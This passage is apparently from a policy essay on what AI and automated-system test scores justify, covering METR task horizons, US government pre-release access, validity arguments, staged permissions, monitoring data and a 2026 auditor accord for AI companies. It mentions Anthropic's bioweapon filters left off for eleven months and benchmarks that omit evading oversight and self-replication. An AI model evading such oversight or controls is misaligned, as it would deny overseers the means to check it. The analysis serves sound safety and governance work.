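An attacker who can retry needs to succeed only once. On the same assumption, a model would complete a 108-hour task only 20% of the time, but ten independent attempts would give an 89% chance of at least one success. The 27-hour figure therefore understates what a persistent attacker might achieve, even though it overstates what an employer can rely on.

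The tasks also limit what the horizon means. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that about 34% of the task collection behind METR's earlier results has public solutions, which models had probably seen in training. METR acknowledges the public solutions. The November figure comes from new, harder tasks, so the objection applies mainly to the older graph. But the new tasks have answers that METR can check, unlike much of the work people want to delegate.

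### What US government testing certifies

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which the US government can access leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare describes the order's effects in "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (October 2026). The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the government has restricted releases anyway. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, three days after the date on their system card, because of an export-control directive. It restored access on 1 July.

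Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed the government its plans and the model's capabilities. At the government's request, it began with a preview for a small group of partners. OpenAI wrote in the card for that preview that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks, and repeated those words in the card dated 9 July. The restriction therefore did not result from a worse rating by OpenAI. The government either judged the same risk differently or had other concerns.

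A company that takes part can truthfully say that officials had access to its model, or a preview of it, before the public did, but it cannot claim on that basis that the model passed a test. According to The Information's "Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework" (November 2026), the administration was still keeping the details from the public in early November. Buyers who hear that a model has been through government testing therefore do not know which version officials examined, what they looked for or what result would have led them to object. The end of a restriction is just as hard to interpret, because officials may have found the model safe, accepted new safeguards or changed their minds about the drawbacks of delay. The testing could still find serious problems that Washington can act on, but it gives the public almost no justification for any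 particular use.

### The companies' defence

The companies can point to releases they held back themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software. In its June announcement of Fable 5, Anthropic recalled that it had hoped to offer such capabilities to everyone once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse. The restriction lasted about two months, during which defenders could use the model to find and fix weaknesses before other people had it.

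*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply to the critic Nathan Calvin in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, listed this delay among the costly choices the company had made for safety. Amodei argued that a company at the frontier can raise standards across the industry by showing that responsible development is possible. Calvin had objected that Anthropic no longer promises to slow down or stop on its own if it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility. Flexibility is useful when tests saturate and thresholds turn out to measure the wrong thing, since a rigid rule could then block a harmless model or let a dangerous one through. But it also means a bad result no longer automatically leads to a pause, so the people who want to release the model decide how much the result matters.

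Companies can also say in their defence that they do not rely on a pre-release test alone. They filter requests, monitor use and can withdraw a model that they run on their own computers, as Anthropic did within days in June. A hospital cannot withdraw a hip implant so easily. These safeguards are a good reason to accept weaker evidence for a hosted model when the likely harms are small and quickly noticed. They are a weaker reason when the model could help someone make a biological weapon, because withdrawing the model does not take back instructions it has already given.

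The defence also assumes the safeguards are running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for eleven months on the platforms where contractors rate Anthropic's models. They were still off when Anthropic published its February report, in which it had not considered those platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It nevertheless raised its risk rating for February from very low to low, and said the discovery pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

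## Rules that tie a score to the conditions in which it was earned

Anthropic's bioweapon filters could help justify a release only while they were running, but on some platforms they were off for eleven months. A permission usually stays in force until someone withdraws it, even though the software, the staff and the users keep changing. Regulators, engineers and researchers have tried to keep permissions tied to their evidence through written limits on use, explicit arguments, permission in stages, monitoring and outside audit. Each of these methods protects some of the six premises better than others.

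### Written limits on use

The simplest approach is to write the test conditions into the permission. In automated driving, engineers call the result an operational design domain: the roads, areas, speeds, weather and times of day the system is designed for. This mainly protects the conditions premise. A company defines the domain, tests the car inside it and builds the car to detect when it is about to leave and either pull over or hand control to a driver. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) treats the domain as part of the safety claim. A company that tested its cars on dry suburban roads needs new evidence before it can claim they are safe in snow.

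Limits are most reliable when the machine enforces them, because a limit in a manual works only if drivers follow it. A robotaxi that cannot accept a trip outside its mapped area, for example, will stay inside it. In 2019 a Tesla using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, hit a lorry crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that a road with cross traffic was outside Autopilot's operational design domain, the conditions it was designed for, and that Tesla had not prevented drivers from using it there. The crash shows how an unenforced limit can fail, but one case can't establish how many crashes an enforced limit would prevent.

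A limit can also be too vague to follow. According to the General Accounting Office, the Patriot's project office warned users four days before the Dhahran attack that very long running times could shift the area the radar searched, but it did not say what counted as very long.

### Arguments that someone can check

A written limit settles where people may use a system but not what its score means. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford guide for policymakers, offer a procedure that mainly protects the measure premise. The reader decides whether a claim is about something directly measurable, such as accuracy at arithmetic, or something abstract, such as intelligence. The reader then writes the claim down and asks five questions about the evidence:

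- Does the test cover all the relevant cases?
- Do its results agree with an established standard?
- Does it measure the intended ability, and not something else such as skill at taking tests?
- Do the results hold in other settings?
- What happens to people when others act on the results?

The guide's main example is GPQA, a benchmark of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, on which experts with doctorates score only 65%. A talk by one of the guide's co-authors, *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, describes a hypothetical developer who reports a score of 87% as a measure of graduate-level reasoning. One user wonders whether the model can write a research paper, and another whether it can help with high-school homework.

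| Claim based on a high GPQA score | Judgement in the guide | What else it would need |
|---|---|---|
| The model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in these three sciences | Mostly supported | Clear guidance on how to interpret the score |
| It can answer graduate-level questions in specialised sciences generally | Needs more evidence | Other fields, such as medicine and engineering, and open-ended questions |
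| It can reason in general | Largely unsupported | Other kinds of reasoning, and comparison with other reasoning tests and real graduate exams |

Salaudeen and colleagues call these ratings subjective, so another reader could rate differently. They also want developers to state, before deployment in critical areas such as healthcare, which claims their tests support and why. That would let an official see where a claim goes beyond the tests without reconstructing the argument. But the guide gives no example of an official who followed the procedure and reached a different decision as a result.

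*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the model capabilities that matter under the European Union's AI Act. None of the questions covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. A regulator worried about losing control of a model would therefore learn nothing about those abilities from its scores on these benchmarks.

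Caban also suggests that losses of validity compound when a test of an AI agent has several stages. If the tasks preserve 70% of what the evaluator wants to measure, the simulated users 80% and the grading 75%, then at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 42% is left. Caban presents this as a heuristic. Nobody can really measure validity as a percentage, and Reynolds's work on joining inferences suggests that two sound stages may support nothing when combined.

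A more practical proposal is to require graders to agree more closely when more depends on the score. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Caban would accept 0.67 for exploratory research but require 0.80 for a score that decides whether a system may be deployed. This requirement guards against inconsistent grading but doesn't fix a bad test. In one case, agents that did nothing passed 38% of airline-booking tasks, and graders who applied the same faulty rule would have agreed on every pass.

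*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) starts from the workplace instead of the score, which helps with the task and procedure premises. A team collects documents about the work and interviews the people who will use the software or be affected by it. The team turns their concerns into observable outcomes and describes how the software might cause each one. It then writes a "Context Brief", listing the evidence still needed and noting whether a computer test can supply it or someone has to watch the system in use.

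In one invented example, a rail company with 1,000 employees wants software to rank applicants for jobs controlling rail operations. Recruiters have many applications and little time, so they may start to accept the top-ranked candidates by default. The brief therefore calls for counting how often recruiters override the ranking and noting whether they read the software's summary before the application, neither of which a test of the ranking's accuracy would measure.

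Holmes and colleagues have not yet tried the method in a real deployment. They warn that it depends on internal documents that are often incomplete or out of date, and on skills that many organisations lack. Office politics may also limit what people are willing to tell the team.

Tying a score to its test conditions doesn't show that the score is enough to justify a use. Engineers address that question with a safety case, a structured argument that one system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its weakness is that the company usually writes the argument and chooses the evidence, so a reviewer has to look for dangers the company never mentioned.

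### Permission in stages, with an end date

Sometimes the missing evidence can come only from using the system. An authority can then allow a small deployment under close supervision, and a larger one if the results meet criteria it set beforehand. Utah's prescribing pilot has such phases. Phasing deployment protects the premises about conditions and task, because each stage tests the system on its real job.

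How fast the stages grow matters more than their size. If a stage of n cases produces no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 3/n. A next stage k times as large would have kn cases, so the number of failures to allow for is

(3/n) × kn = 3k.

Doubling the number of cases could produce up to about six failures, and a tenfold increase up to about 30, whether the earlier stage had 100 cases or 100,000. An authority that could not tolerate 30 failures should therefore expand more slowly.

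This calculation assumes that failures are detected before the next stage begins. A harmful prescription may take months to cause symptoms, so a six-week stage could appear free of failures when it was not. The calculation also assumes that the checks stay the same from one stage to the next.

An end date on a permission protects the system premise, since software rarely stays the same for long. It also requires the user to return with evidence when the permission expires, instead of leaving a critic to show that it is out of date. This is why Lee and colleagues suggested that clearances for medical devices should expire.

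An end date achieves little if renewal is automatic. New York's gunshot-detection contract had an end date, but the police said that an evaluation before then was not feasible, and renewed the contract. Permission has to lapse without new evidence, and the evaluation has to start early enough to finish before the end date. Even then, an organisation that has dismissed the staff who used to do the work will find it hard to let the permission lapse.

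### What monitoring data can support

Monitoring can reveal that a premise has become false since the test. The operator records what the system does, investigates failures and restricts the system if it performs worse than expected. In Essex, monitoring led to a pause after a run of false alerts. But people often use monitoring records more ambitiously, to show how capable a system is or that it is better than a rival.

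Lin and colleagues examine this problem in automated driving. Under California's older rules, companies testing automated cars reported their mileage and every disengagement, meaning each time the automated system gave up control or the test driver took over. The state described these reports as records of each company's activity, not as comparisons between companies. Companies chose their own routes and testing strategies, so one that tested on difficult streets could expect more disengagements. Federal crash reports may be incomplete or unverified, several can describe the same crash, and they omit the mileage needed to calculate a rate.

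Adding the mileage is not enough if the companies drive in different places, as these invented figures show.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Suburban roads | 18 crashes in 1.8 million miles (10 per million) | 1 crash in 0.2 million miles (5 per million) |
| City centre | 12 crashes in 0.2 million miles (60 per million) | 32 crashes in 0.8 million miles (40 per million) |
| All roads | 30 crashes in 2 million miles (15 per million) | 33 crashes in 1 million miles (33 per million) |

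Company B has more than twice the overall crash rate but a lower rate on both kinds of road. A regulator who ranked the companies by overall crash rate would favour the worse system.

In a better comparison, researchers set crashes in 7.14 million miles of driverless travel by Waymo's cars against estimates for human drivers. Waymo's involvement was useful because public crash databases do not contain the mileage, but it also gave the company a part in judging its own cars. Lin and colleagues call this the tension between access and independence. They would let operators take part if the operators disclose their data, definitions and methods, and if outsiders repeat the analysis where possible.

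Even 7.14 million miles is too few to show whether the cars have fatal crashes less often than human drivers do. If human drivers have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a company's cars would need to drive about 300 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher.

Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", a written statement that evaluators would complete before using such data to compare systems. It would define the capability, the opportunities for failure, the conditions covered, how events get into the record, and who controls the data and chooses the comparison. Evaluators would start from the decision they need to make and work back to the data, so they would have to plan the records before deployment, which most of PredPol's customers failed to do. Lin and colleagues do not test whether the contract improves anyone's conclusions.

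### Outside auditors for AI companies

Audits are most useful for the system and procedure premises because an auditor can check whether the other instruments are working. New York's auditors found what the gunshot score left out, and METR found that Anthropic's evidence was too weak to rule out misalignment. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have now agreed to hire outside auditors.

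The promise comes from an accord that company leaders signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

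*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to convene the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

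The standards the auditors will apply are still unclear. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, but they may hire auditors a month before their own minimum standards are due. An auditor who starts promptly may have only a company's draft to check against. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai's firm sells AI assessments and would probably gain from stricter rules, but the criticism is fair.

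One possible model is a new service that combines an established examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter. The companies have not said that their auditors will use it.

The description of the auditor's job has also shifted. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether controls work, but by December the White House was describing an auditor hired "to monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. These tasks differ because a filter can work as designed on a model that is dangerous in some other way. An auditor who checked whether controls were running might well have noticed that Anthropic's filters were off, but only if the audit covered the contractors' platforms, which Anthropic had left out of its own risk report. Desai warns that customers may mistake a favourable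 report with a narrow scope for a broader endorsement.

It is also unclear what would happen after a bad report. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

### One deployment, premise by premise

Suppose a hospital has no interpreter at night and wants to use translation software to give Spanish-speaking patients their discharge instructions. The supplier reports a score of 97%, which means bilingual reviewers judged 1,940 of 2,000 sentences from health leaflets to be accurate.

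| Premise | Evidence held | Evidence missing | Instrument that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Share of sentences translated accurately | How many errors could harm a patient | Validity argument |
| System | The hospital would install the version tested | Whether later updates perform as well | Permission for one version, with an end date |
| Conditions | The test used health topics and Spanish | Results on doctors' hurried, abbreviated notes | Written limits and a trial on past notes |
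| Task | The software can translate general advice | Whether it translates one patient's doses and dates correctly | Validity argument and a supervised first stage |
| Procedure | Reviewers read every sentence in the test | What happens when nobody on duty reads Spanish | Context specification and next-day checks |
| Sufficiency | None | The harm from present practice, and a limit on dangerous errors | Safety case, with the limit set in advance |

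If 3% of sentences contain an error and errors are independent, 46% of 20-sentence discharge sheets would contain at least one (1 − 0.97²⁰). Most errors might be harmless, but some would not be. If the software left the English word "once" untranslated in "once a day", a Spanish speaker could read it as the Spanish word for eleven. If one error in 50 were dangerous, about 1.2% of sheets would contain a dangerous error.

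The hospital could begin with 300 patients over three months, using only the tested version and excluding anyone who takes insulin or a blood thinner. An interpreter would check every sheet the next morning and phone the patient about any serious mistake. If 1.2% of sheets are dangerous, the interpreter should find three or four, enough to warn the hospital before it expands. An outside auditor could later confirm that the morning checks happen.

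### Safeguards that become ceremonies

A hospital could also fill in that table in an afternoon, file it and still install the software on every ward. Power found that auditors could reassure people by checking records instead of the work itself, and all five instruments produce records. The instruments might make matters worse, because a permission that comes with a validity argument, a monitoring plan and an auditor's letter looks much better supported than one that comes with only a score of 97%.

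The best answer is to test the checks themselves. The hospital could slip a few sheets with wrong doses into the pile the interpreter checks each morning. An AI company's board could switch off a filter on a test account without telling the auditor. If nobody noticed, the people in charge would know the check was not working. Publishing the scope of each audit, and how often audits have led to a refusal or a delay, would also help outsiders judge them.

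This answer depends on someone in authority wanting to know. A company that pays its own auditor can plant faults that are easy to find. Even an effective check may change nothing. In New York, the police kept the system although the auditors had done their job.

### Limits that keep useful systems out

Strict rules can also harm the people they are meant to protect. The hospital's night patients go home with instructions in English. Suppose 5% of them make a dangerous mistake with their medicine as a result, compared with 1.2% if they used the software. If the hospital refused the software for three months while it gathered evidence, about 11 more patients out of 300 would make a dangerous mistake. Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge that poor measurement can lead to needless restrictions on safe systems as well as false confidence in unsafe ones. The assurance process can also be expensive,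 and Desai warns that small developers may be unable to afford it.

Staged permission is the best reply because it lets most patients use the software while the hospital collects the evidence. The hospital can also match the checks to the harm a program could cause, so one that translates the cafeteria menu needs almost no checking.

But even with staging, the first 300 patients bear more of the risk than later ones, and the patients on insulin, whom the hospital excludes for their safety, may need clear instructions most. Some releases can't be staged, because a company that publishes a model's files for anyone to download cannot take them back. The comparison also depends on which alternatives the hospital considers. The software might be more dangerous than telephone interpreters, which the hospital could pay for instead.
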